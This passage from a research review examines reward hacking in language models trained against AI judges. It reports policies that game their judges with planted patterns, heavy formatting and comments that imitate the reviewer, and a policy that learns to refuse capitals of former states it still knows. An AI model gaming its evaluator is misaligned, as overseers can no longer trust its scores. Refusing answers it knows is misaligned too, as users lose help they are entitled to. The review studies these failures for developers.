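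False positives had the opposite effect, because the policy received more reward by producing more of them. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output in a group then received the same reward, so learning stopped. Longer training would not have helped, but occasional rewards from a true check can help.

The same kind of flaw led to very different results with two different keywords. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with the faultless checker. In both cases the policy adopted the whole style that goes with the word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answer. An answer that begins with "Certainly" usually continues with ordinary working, but one that mentions Python continues with a program, and since the policy could not run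 programs, it invented the result.

Egashira and colleagues measured this association with what they call the conditional advantage:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σᵢ A*ᵢ, summed over the outputs i in Sₜ

Sₜ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger t, and A*ᵢ is the advantage that output i would get from a perfect check. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token sequences as triggers. When the trigger was common at the start, the true score collapsed if C(t) was negative, and it plateaued if C(t) was positive. Rare triggers with a positive C(t) could also spread, because the policy learned them along with correct solutions. Those with a negative C(t) disappeared before they did any damage.

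One of their comparisons shows that a judge with a lower error rate can produce a worse result. They changed the checker that accepts approximate answers so that it accepted them only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This lowered the false-positive rate at the start but worsened the final score, particularly for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably pushed the policy steadily in the accepted direction, whereas errors on both sides had at least kept it near the correct answer.

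These errors were artificial and were tested one at a time on an easy task. Real judges have several flaws at once, and nobody knows them all in advance. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) examines how quickly reward feedback alone can reveal a flaw. Ray wrote faulty checkers for mathematics and for software commands, then submitted candidate answers drawn from a fixed pool. In all 100 trials for each task, four submissions were enough to find a wrong answer that earned reward. The speed depends on how many exploitable answers the pool contains, and in training the pool consists of the answers the policy writes.

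### Exposure: what the policy writes and the judge accepts

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measured the policy as well as the judge. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded outputs it can be expected to produce in one training step:

exposure = N · p · FPR

A pattern earns about N × p × FPR rewards per step, where N is the number of outputs per step, p is the share of the policy's outputs that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of questions on which the judge accepts it. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 rewards. A pattern that the policy produces only 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as more dangerous, but the policy gets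 more than four times as many rewards from the first.

The policy in their experiment was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 patterns that earlier researchers had used to fool judges, such as stray symbols, bare claims that the answer is correct and instructions addressed to the judge. The policy almost never produced these patterns before the researchers introduced them, with only 19 in 174,760 outputs. To introduce them, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with flawed answers that contained the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers trained three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. This changed how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often the judge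 accepted it.

They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each, against seven judges, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Three of the runs were controls without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when its share of accepted wrong outputs had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row, which happened in 12 runs. The first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of these runs. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of them, and it was the pattern the policy had written most often at the start in only 2.

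Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. By then, the winning pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. At a constant 3 rewards per step, the first pattern in the example would earn that many in about 80 to 260 steps. In practice it would take fewer, since each reward makes the pattern more common. At its initial rate, the second pattern would need at least 340 steps, which is longer than the whole run. In the actual runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited.

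A judge's accuracy did not help predict exploitation. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. Huang and colleagues had seen the same reversal earlier. The false-positive rate for each pattern was more useful than overall accuracy. In the runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one in 93.7% of comparisons. Exposure did only slightly better on this measure, at 97.4%, so it mainly improved the prediction of which flaw comes first.

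All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before training. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The reason lies in how GRPO compares outputs. In a group of eight, of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted output gets the advantage

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

A is about 2.5 if the judge accepts only one output and about 0.5 if it accepts six. (These values are slightly lower than the earlier GRPO formula gives, because the software used the sample standard deviation.) On a hard problem, an accepted trick may be the only output that gets a reward, so the update strengthens it almost five times as much as it would in a group with six accepted outputs. In the first ten steps of the actual runs, the judges that proved exploitable accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and almost two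 thirds on easy ones, and the advantage differed by a factor of about 2.6 on average.

Rejected attempts also affect training, so on average an update makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other outputs. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, training makes it more common on hard problems, where the judge accepts 20% of outputs, but rarer on easy problems, where the judge accepts 65%. This is bad for the developer because hard problems are where the policy has the most to learn.

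To test the effect of a patch, Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern, and recorded beforehand which pattern they expected to win. They were right in three of the four runs. When they blocked the previous winner, the policy found another flaw only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure also predicts little about what happens after the first exploit. Once one trick fills most of a group, a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it if the policy still occasionally writes that pattern.

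The policy was small, and the 12 cases came from only three fine-tuned versions of one model, with planted examples making up about a quarter of their fine-tuning data. Six further runs used only two planted patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure predicted the winner in all six. But none of the control runs without planted patterns led to exploitation, so the study does not show how often a policy would discover these tricks on its own. Newer judges are also harder to fool. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted almost none of them, except for a single stray symbol, which it accepted on 84.7% of problems.

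### An accidental exploit

Some features that influence judges, such as headings and bullet points, are common in ordinary outputs, so nobody needs to plant them. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident in a project on another subject. Su was training four models, each with four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. For questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information, the reward came from GPT-4o, which saw the correct answer. One run trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on these questions alone. After about 400 steps, its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

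The model had not learned any new facts. At the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of its answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions as correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer, compared with 8.0% before training. Searching the text for the correct answer is a crude test because it can miss correct answers that are worded differently. But the search and the judge gave similar results for the untrained model, so missed answers are unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 25 points. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy in this sample is so much lower than in the training curve.

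The policy had started to write long answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of invented background. To test whether the formatting mattered, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat several models' answers without changing their content, then judged them again. Judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points for models that had not learned to write this way. For the policy, it rose by 10 points on SimpleQA but fell by 4 on HotpotQA. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the policy's scores fell on both sets. If the reformatting models also corrected some answers, the effect of formatting is smaller than these results suggest.

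Su ran the judge five times on the same SimpleQA answers, and the results varied by less than a percentage point around their average. The judge made the same mistakes almost every time, so random error cannot explain the case, and averaging repeated verdicts would not have removed the mistakes.

The exploit appeared in one of the four models trained only on HotpotQA, and in none of the runs with mixed rewards. Su then replaced the judge's long instructions with a short question about whether the two answers mean the same, and never saw the problem again. This is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. If each run has a 1 in 16 chance of producing the exploit, 16 new runs with the original judge would all avoid it about 36% of the time.

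### Mistakes that many questions share

Some judge errors, such as a preference for headings, affect the verdict on almost every question, while others, such as misreading a particular answer key, affect only one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied whether this difference matters when the total number of errors stays the same. Their policy was a network with about 100,000 parameters that learned the 64 products of pairs of numbers from 2 to 9. It could give only 100 answers, so they could calculate the exact probability of each one at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

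For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong number. The wrong number was different for every problem in one version and the same for all 64 in another, with further versions in between. The checker's false-positive rate was the same in every version. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong number, but was 16% when all problems shared one. The true score was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

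The difference arises because a network uses the same parameters for all questions. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one question, the update makes that answer more likely on other questions too. When the checker rejects the answer, the update makes it less likely, even on questions where it would have earned a reward. Updates from the other questions therefore counteract an error the checker makes on only one question, but not an error it makes on every question. To confirm this, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the effect of sharing a wrong number disappeared.

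By their analysis, a wrong answer tends to spread roughly when the share of questions on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's overall acceptance rate. This share gives more weight to questions where the policy is already likely to give that answer. The acceptance rate rises as the policy improves, so a wrong answer that spreads early in training may decline later. Lyu and colleagues reached much the same condition with a different approach, because their false-positive rate is also the share of questions on which a judge accepts a given pattern.

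The size of the effect depended heavily on the training settings. With the standard settings, the ten runs with a shared wrong number ended with 2% to 56% of rewarded answers wrong, and that share fell during training in five of them. With larger training steps, all ten runs amplified the shared error. At the two largest step sizes, even errors confined to one problem grew. The researchers had taught the network the wrong answers beforehand, and they hypothesize that the effect extends to full-sized language models.

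If it holds there, developers should choose carefully which errors to repair. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a checker. One removed a wrong answer that all problems shared, and the other removed a different wrong answer for each problem. The first repair led to a true score of 98.7% and the second to 90.9%. With larger training steps, the gap grew to 38 points. The policy's reward was at least 97% of the maximum in every case, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

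## The same model trained with a judge and with the truth

A judge's error rates do not determine how good the trained model will be. The direct test is to train one copy of a model with the judge and another with an answer key, then score both with the key. Four studies published between July and November 2026 did this. In some runs, the judge-trained copy did as well as the key-trained copy, and in others it scored far below its level before training.

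### The share of the gain kept

Let T₀ be the policy's true score before training, T_judge its true score after training with a judge, and T_outcome its true score after training with outcome checks. Then

share kept = (T_judge − T₀) / (T_outcome − T₀)

If a policy starts at 60% correct and reaches 80% when trained with an answer key but 70% when trained with a judge, training with the judge produced half of the gain. A share of zero means training with the judge did not change the true score, and a negative share means it made the policy worse. The share can exceed 100% if the answer-key check makes mistakes, for example by rejecting correct answers in an unusual form.

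The true score can peak early and then fall, so the share at the peak can differ from the share at the end. A developer without outcome checks gets the share at whatever step training stops.

The measure is unstable when outcome training raises the score only slightly. In the example, an error of one point in T_judge changes the share by five percentage points. If training with the answer key had raised the score by only three points, the same error would change the share by 33 percentage points. If outcome training gains nothing, the share is undefined. The shares below are calculated from the true scores that the four studies report.

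### A peak that only true scores can locate

Kenton and colleagues trained the most capable policy in these comparisons, a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on the competition-style mathematics problems described earlier. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged during training. It could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy solved slightly fewer at the start but quickly overtook the judge.

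The policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% when the reward came from the judge's votes and at 77.3% when it came from the answer key. If the policy had started at 66.7%, training with the judge would have gained 5.9 points, or 56% of the 10.6 points gained with the answer key. A lower start would raise that share (to 62% for a start of 65%), so 56% is a minimum. The estimate for the judge combines three runs, but the one for the answer key comes from a single run.

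After the peak, accuracy fell while the judge's reward kept rising. The policy had started to insert comments that imitated the judge or another reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them at 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, took shortcuts in its derivations and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The paper shows the fall in accuracy as a curve but gives no final figure, so the size of the drop can't be calculated.

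A developer cannot tell from the reward where the peak is, because the reward rises both when the policy gives more correct answers and when the judge accepts more wrong ones. The first effect is larger before the peak and the second is larger after it, but the reward rises either way. Kenton and colleagues found the best step of each run by checking answers against the key. The 56% is therefore what a developer could keep with the labels that the judge was supposed to replace.

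Testing on new questions does not solve this if the judge also scores the test. In these experiments, the judge's reward rose almost as much on held-out questions as on training questions, whereas the answer-key reward rose much less on held-out questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on nearly every question, while a mathematical skill applies to fewer of them. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that errors shared by many questions are the ones that spread.

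*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A policy trained on a model's answers to questions about the policy's work improved strongly at first. When the researchers continued training well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept increasing. Stopping early could avoid the collapse, but they used accuracy on labelled validation questions to choose the stopping point.

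Some warning signs can be seen without labels. For example, the judge's assessments may shrink. Another sign appears in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch of outputs pushes on the policy's parameters, increased as the exploitation set in. A developer could inspect the outputs when the norm rises, but the researchers knew that the rise coincided with exploitation because they were also tracking true accuracy.

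### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Training with a judge does not always produce an initial gain. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After brief training on worked solutions, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter one solved 61%. Wang paired them with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, making 12 pairs. The judges saw no reference answers and answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang used no KL penalty.

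The table shows the results for the larger policy, averaged over two to four runs for each reward.

| Reward | Largest gain at any evaluation | Accuracy after 150 steps (start: 61%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +5.5 points | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | +3.4 points | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | +3.0 points | 59% |
| Qwen3-0.6B judge | +0.3 points | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B judge | −0.5 points | 44% |
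| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | +3.7 points | 43% |

Chance alone could produce the largest gains, because each is the best of 20 to 25 evaluations, and a single evaluation on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Taken literally, these gains would put the share kept at the peak between −9% and 67%. None of the 12 pairs gained more than 3.7 points on average. Wang did not rule out small gains, and one run with the 3-billion-parameter judge gained 8.5 points.

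To test whether the training method could have improved these policies at all, Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward and evaluated the results on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of improvement under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no gain. The share of its lack of improvement due to the judges is therefore undefined, and the experiment does not show that a judge prevented it from improving.

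Judges could still harm the smaller policy. When OLMo-2-1B was the judge, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept nearly all of its answers. With the best judge, the larger policy kept about 0% of the gain at the end of training. With the worst, it lost 18 points, more than three times what training with the answer key had added.

Most of the accepted errors were ordinary wrong solutions, written fluently. In one example, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

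All these accuracies come from greedy decoding, in which the policy always chooses the most likely next word fragment. Judges did much better when accuracy was measured on the random samples used in training. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the accuracy of the larger policy's training outputs rose from 51% to a peak of 74%, a gain of 23 percentage points. The answer key produced the same gain, from 52% to 75%.

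Wang examined this difference on held-out problems after 50 steps with the same judge. Accuracy had risen by 23 points on random samples but by only 3.5 points with greedy decoding, with an interval from −2.4 to 9.4. The policy had mostly learned to give its most likely answer more consistently. This helps someone who receives one random sample, but greedy decoding would have given them the same benefit without training. The early gain from training with the answer key was of the same kind. By step 150, though, training with the key had also improved the larger policy's greedy answers, unlike training with the judges.

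### The judge's ability and its lead over the policy

Kenton and colleagues argue that reward hacking becomes worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang asked whether this difference in ability matters, or only the judge's own ability. Wang measured ability by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has 1.

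To measure how deeply training fooled a judge, Wang rescaled its false-positive rate:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the rate before training, so h is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. Results from two judge-policy pairs that Wang selected in advance suggest that the judge's lead over the policy is not decisive. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. Yet the 3-billion-parameter judge reached h = 0.5 sooner, after about 26 steps rather than 90, and later levelled off higher, at 0.82 rather than 0.41.

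Across all 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69). AUC's correlation with the lead was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Larger judges from the same family were also fooled less. Against the small policy, Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters levelled off at 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the Llama judge with 8 billion parameters reached 0.67 and the OLMo judge with 7 billion reached 0.85.

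Twelve pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy, so Wang barely tested the situation that concerns Kenton and colleagues. The result also applies only to general-purpose models used as judges, since fine-tuned judges can be more accurate and easier to exploit.

### How far the judge's score can exceed the truth

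The share kept measures only ability. Whether training also made errors more convincing shows in the gap between the judge's score and the true score. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives a limit on this gap. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and let a and b again be the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The judge's overall pass rate is then

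pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Subtracting the true score p gives the gap:

gap = (1 − p)a − pb

The false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, and the last term can only lower the gap. Therefore

gap ≤ 1 − p

A policy that is right 90% of the time can inflate its judged accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, while one that is right 20% of the time can inflate it by up to 80.

Zhou tested this on GSM8K with Qwen3 models that served as both policy and judge, and trained them with direct preference optimization in two rounds of 128 questions each. This method takes pairs of outputs for the same question and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 20.9% of questions correctly. As a judge, it accepted 96.4% of its correct answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones. By the formula, its pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791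 × 0.651, or 72%, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy was already 51 points. After training, the pass rate was 94% and accuracy was 20%. The gap had grown to 74 points, close to the maximum of 80 at that accuracy.

In a control experiment, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but used the correct answers to decide which outputs to prefer. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, whereas the judge-trained policy's accuracy did not improve. The gap changed by less than one point in the control, which shows that its growth in the judge-trained policy came from rewarding the judge's approval.

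To see what happens when a policy makes many errors, Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by switching off its reasoning and requiring it to return a final answer with a short trace in a fixed format. The gap was much smaller with normal reasoning or on questions that the policy answered well.

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
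| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, a variant of GSM8K, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The 74-point gap therefore comes from a policy that fails most of the time, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate for a typical training run. With normal reasoning there were fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54% of them after training.

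The largest possible gap also depends on the accuracy at the time of measurement. Zhou uses starting accuracy as a practical guide because accuracy stayed flat in these experiments. In Wang's run with the OLMo-2-1B judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, so the largest possible gap grew from 67 to 98 points. The actual gap came close to that maximum because the judge's pass rate was nearly 100%.

Qwen3-14B, a judge that took no part in training, accepted 57% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. A developer who used one of these judges for an independent evaluation would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

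Not every run led to exploitation. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the pass rate rose in three of five runs, from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. It did not rise in the other two. The pass rate can also be lower than true accuracy, if the judge rejects more correct answers than it accepts wrong ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with a judge calibrated so that its probabilities matched how often answers were right. The average reward from this judge stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy, compared with 9 to 13 points below for a judge built on the same model without this calibration. Both judges were somewhat too strict, and the policy did not learn to fool either of them in that time.

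### Judges that matched the answer key

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, report the most favourable results for judges, from 814 training runs. Their two main policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the policy is more likely to be right than wrong.

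Each run used 750 questions and 120 steps. Yue and Vance then recalculated the reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, using true correctness on new questions. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer key or if Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged it correct in an audit with the reference answer. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of the answers on which they reached a verdict.

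The next table shows true scores on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. The brackets show the share of the gain that was kept. The last column shows how many capitals of former states the policies knew before training but refused to name afterwards. The thresholds are explained below the table.

| Reward | Qwen policy | Llama policy | Known capitals refused (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
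| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% / 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference answer | 72.8 (123%) | 84.2 (117%) | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown the reference answer | 72.6 (120%) | 85.9 (173%) | 0% / 0% |
| OLMo-2-13B, default threshold | 71.9 (108%) | 83.5 (93%) | 0% / 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default threshold | 65.5 (3%) | 81.7 (33%) | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% of answers | 70.4 (84%) | 74.3 (−213%) | 15% / 88% |
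| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% of answers | 66.9 (26%) | 69.0 (−390%) | 82% / 98% |

These judges return a probability that the answer is correct. By default they accept any answer rated above 50%, and a higher threshold makes them stricter.

The percentages are rough because the answer key added only 3 to 6 points. Sonnet also took part in the evaluation, which may favour policies that it trained, so a share above 100% does not show that a judge is better than the key. Averages over both policies on PopQA and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, are more reliable. On these averages, Sonnet and the answer key each raised the true score by about 4.3 points, so Sonnet kept about 100% of the gain. The Qwen3.5-9B judge kept 3% at its default threshold. When it accepted only 35% of answers, the true score fell, giving a share of about −96%.

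On a third set, NQ-open, the answer key was a poor check. It rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that the audit accepted. Training with the key lowered the Llama policy's true score from 61.1 to 59.8, while training with Sonnet as the judge raised it to 65.2. The share is undefined for this set because training with the key produced no gain.

A judge of about the policy's size, such as OLMo-2-13B, can also do well. At its default threshold, it accepted 18% of the Qwen policy's wrong answers and 21% of the Llama policy's, while the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 33% and 49%. At a 49% acceptance rate, a wrong answer gets the Llama policy almost as much reward on average as abstaining, so training gives it little incentive to abstain. After training with the Qwen3.5-9B judge, the Llama policy abstained on 1% of new questions and gave wrong answers to 18%, compared with 11% wrong answers after training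 with the answer key.

These successes are less impressive because a simple rule let the untrained models do about as well. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and had it abstain where the answers agreed least, as often as the trained policy did. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. The policies had mainly learned to do in one attempt what they could already do with 32. Training with the judge or the key corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than training on the policy's own majority answers, which used neither.

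### How twelve answers removed a category

Developers can discourage wrong answers by making a judge stricter, but a stricter judge also rejects more correct ones. Before training, 83% of the Llama policy's PopQA answers were correct. A judge that accepts only about 37% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or 55%, of the correct ones, even if every answer it accepts is correct. It then matters which correct answers the judge rejects.

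The Qwen3.5-9B judge was less confident about states that no longer exist. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but at the strictest setting it accepted only answers above 0.98. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. The Llama policy answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

To see what the policy had learned from this, Yue and Vance asked it for the capitals of 270 former and 65 present-day states that were not in the training questions. Before training, the Llama policy could name the capitals of 187 of the former states. After training, it replied "I don't know" for 98% of these, including the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It refused to answer for only 1% of the present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy gave the correct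 capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so training had not erased the knowledge.

They then tested whether the 12 answers were the cause by replacing the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge and changing only the verdicts on those answers. The Llama policy refused 31% of the former capitals it knew with none of the 12 rejected, 85% with four rejected, and 97% with all 12 rejected. With a more lenient list that accepted about as many answers as the answer key, the figure rose from 5% to 90%.

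Egashira and colleagues found that false negatives do little lasting damage when a policy can avoid them by changing its format. Here, however, no rewording would have made the judge accept "Rome", and only "I don't know" reliably received some reward. The policy even refused to give 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer (a false positive), however, the policy usually memorized it for that question only, and about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. This again agrees with Li and colleagues' results.

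Accuracy and abstention rates do not reveal the lost category. Yue and Vance compared the judge-trained policies with others trained on an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, adjusted so that both groups abstained equally often. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained policies withheld 25.5 answers they knew and the others withheld 26.6, but training with the judges had concentrated the refusals in certain categories.

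A developer might even choose a judge with this flaw because its overall results look good. When the Qwen3.5-9B judge's threshold was set so that it accepted as many answers as the key did, the Llama policy gave a third as many wrong answers as at the default threshold, and its true score barely changed (81.0 instead of 81.7). But the policy also declined to name 42% of the former capitals it knew (10% to 68% across runs). Equally strict random rejections removed 4% to 5% of them.

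Strict judges also led the Llama policy to refuse 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that it had reliably answered before, compared with 42% under random rejections and 3% under the answer key. A majority vote of five judges also removed the former capitals. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in decisions about harmful and harmless requests, but the judges' mistakes there did not cluster by category. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in longer, open-ended answers.

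### Why the results differ

The table brings together the shares from all four studies. For Yue and Vance it uses the averages over PopQA and TriviaQA.

| Study | Gain from outcome training | Judge | Share kept at the peak | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | At least 10.6 points | Weaker than the trained policy, writes out its reasoning | At least 56% | Lower, not stated |
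| Wang, larger policy | 5.4 points | Five small judges, no reasoning | No detectable gain | About 0% to below −300% |
| Wang, smaller policy | None detectable | Seven small judges, no reasoning | Undefined | Undefined |
| Zhou | About 3 points | The policy itself | Not reported | About 0% |
| Yue and Vance | 4.3 points | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not reported | About 100% |
| Yue and Vance | 4.3 points | Qwen3.5-9B, default threshold | Not reported | 3% |
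| Yue and Vance | 4.3 points | Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% of answers | Not reported | −96% |

The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones explains part of the variation. It separated the better judges from the worse ones in Wang's experiments, and Sonnet from the default Qwen3.5-9B judge in Yue and Vance's. But the same Qwen3.5-9B judge also produced very different results at different thresholds.

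The tasks also gave the policies different opportunities to persuade the judge. In the mathematics experiments, the judge read a whole solution, which the policy could make more convincing without making it correct. Yue and Vance asked for only a few words and limited answers to 32 tokens, which left no room for a persuasive derivation. They also used a KL penalty, which probably prevented larger drops in accuracy. In two Llama runs without the penalty, a lenient judge reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 74.9% to 38.6%.

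Finally, the tasks differed in how much the policy could learn from the answer key. On the factual questions it mostly learned when to abstain, and its own samples already contained that information. Training on the policy's own majority answers, with no judge or key, came within 0.2 points of training with the key on average, though choosing how many samples must agree required some labels. Sonnet therefore kept the whole gain on a task where outcome checks added little to what the policy's samples already provided. The mathematics problems in the study by Kenton and colleagues are closer to the cases where developers want outcome grounding, because the policy had much more to learn from the key. On those problems, training with the judge fell at least 4.7 points short of training with the key even at its best step, and identifying that step required the key.

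## Rubrics and judges where no outcome check exists

Kenton and colleagues could locate the peak of their training run because every mathematics problem had an answer key. No such key exists for advice to a patient, a research plan or a short story. To find out whether training improved such outputs, researchers have to estimate the true score, usually with a stronger judge than the one used in training. If both judges make the same mistakes, the estimate rises with the reward even if the outputs have not improved.

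### Estimating the true score

Medicine has a fairly good substitute for an answer key. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and a judge only decides whether a response meets them. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a study of training with reusable medical rubrics, evaluates its models on the physicians' criteria rather than its own to avoid circular results. It cites a validation on 60,896 examples in which GPT-4.1, the usual judge, agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes.

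This is evidence that GPT-4.1 can read ordinary responses. It does not show how GPT-4.1 treats responses from a policy that has spent hundreds of steps learning to satisfy a similar judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score J as

J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is the true score, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. Averaging over many responses removes most of the noise. Subtracting the evaluating judge's score from the training judge's score then leaves

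J_train − J_eval = B_train − B_eval

Suppose a policy learns a style that adds 30 points to the training judge's score without improving anything. If the style has no effect on a second evaluator's score, the gap between the two scores is 30 points. If it adds 20 points to the second evaluator's score, the gap is only 10, and the other 20 points look like improvement.

Different judges often share biases. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour familiar text and the outputs of related models, and concludes that a judge's agreement with a model is not independent verification. In Zhou's experiments on mathematics, judges from two other model families also accepted more wrong answers after the policy trained against a Qwen judge.

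### Credit that a stronger panel refused

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tried to reduce this problem by using three evaluators from different companies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. The reward was the weighted average from Gunjal and colleagues' study, extended to criteria with negative weights:

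R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over wₖ > 0) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over wₖ < 0)] / Σ |wₖ|

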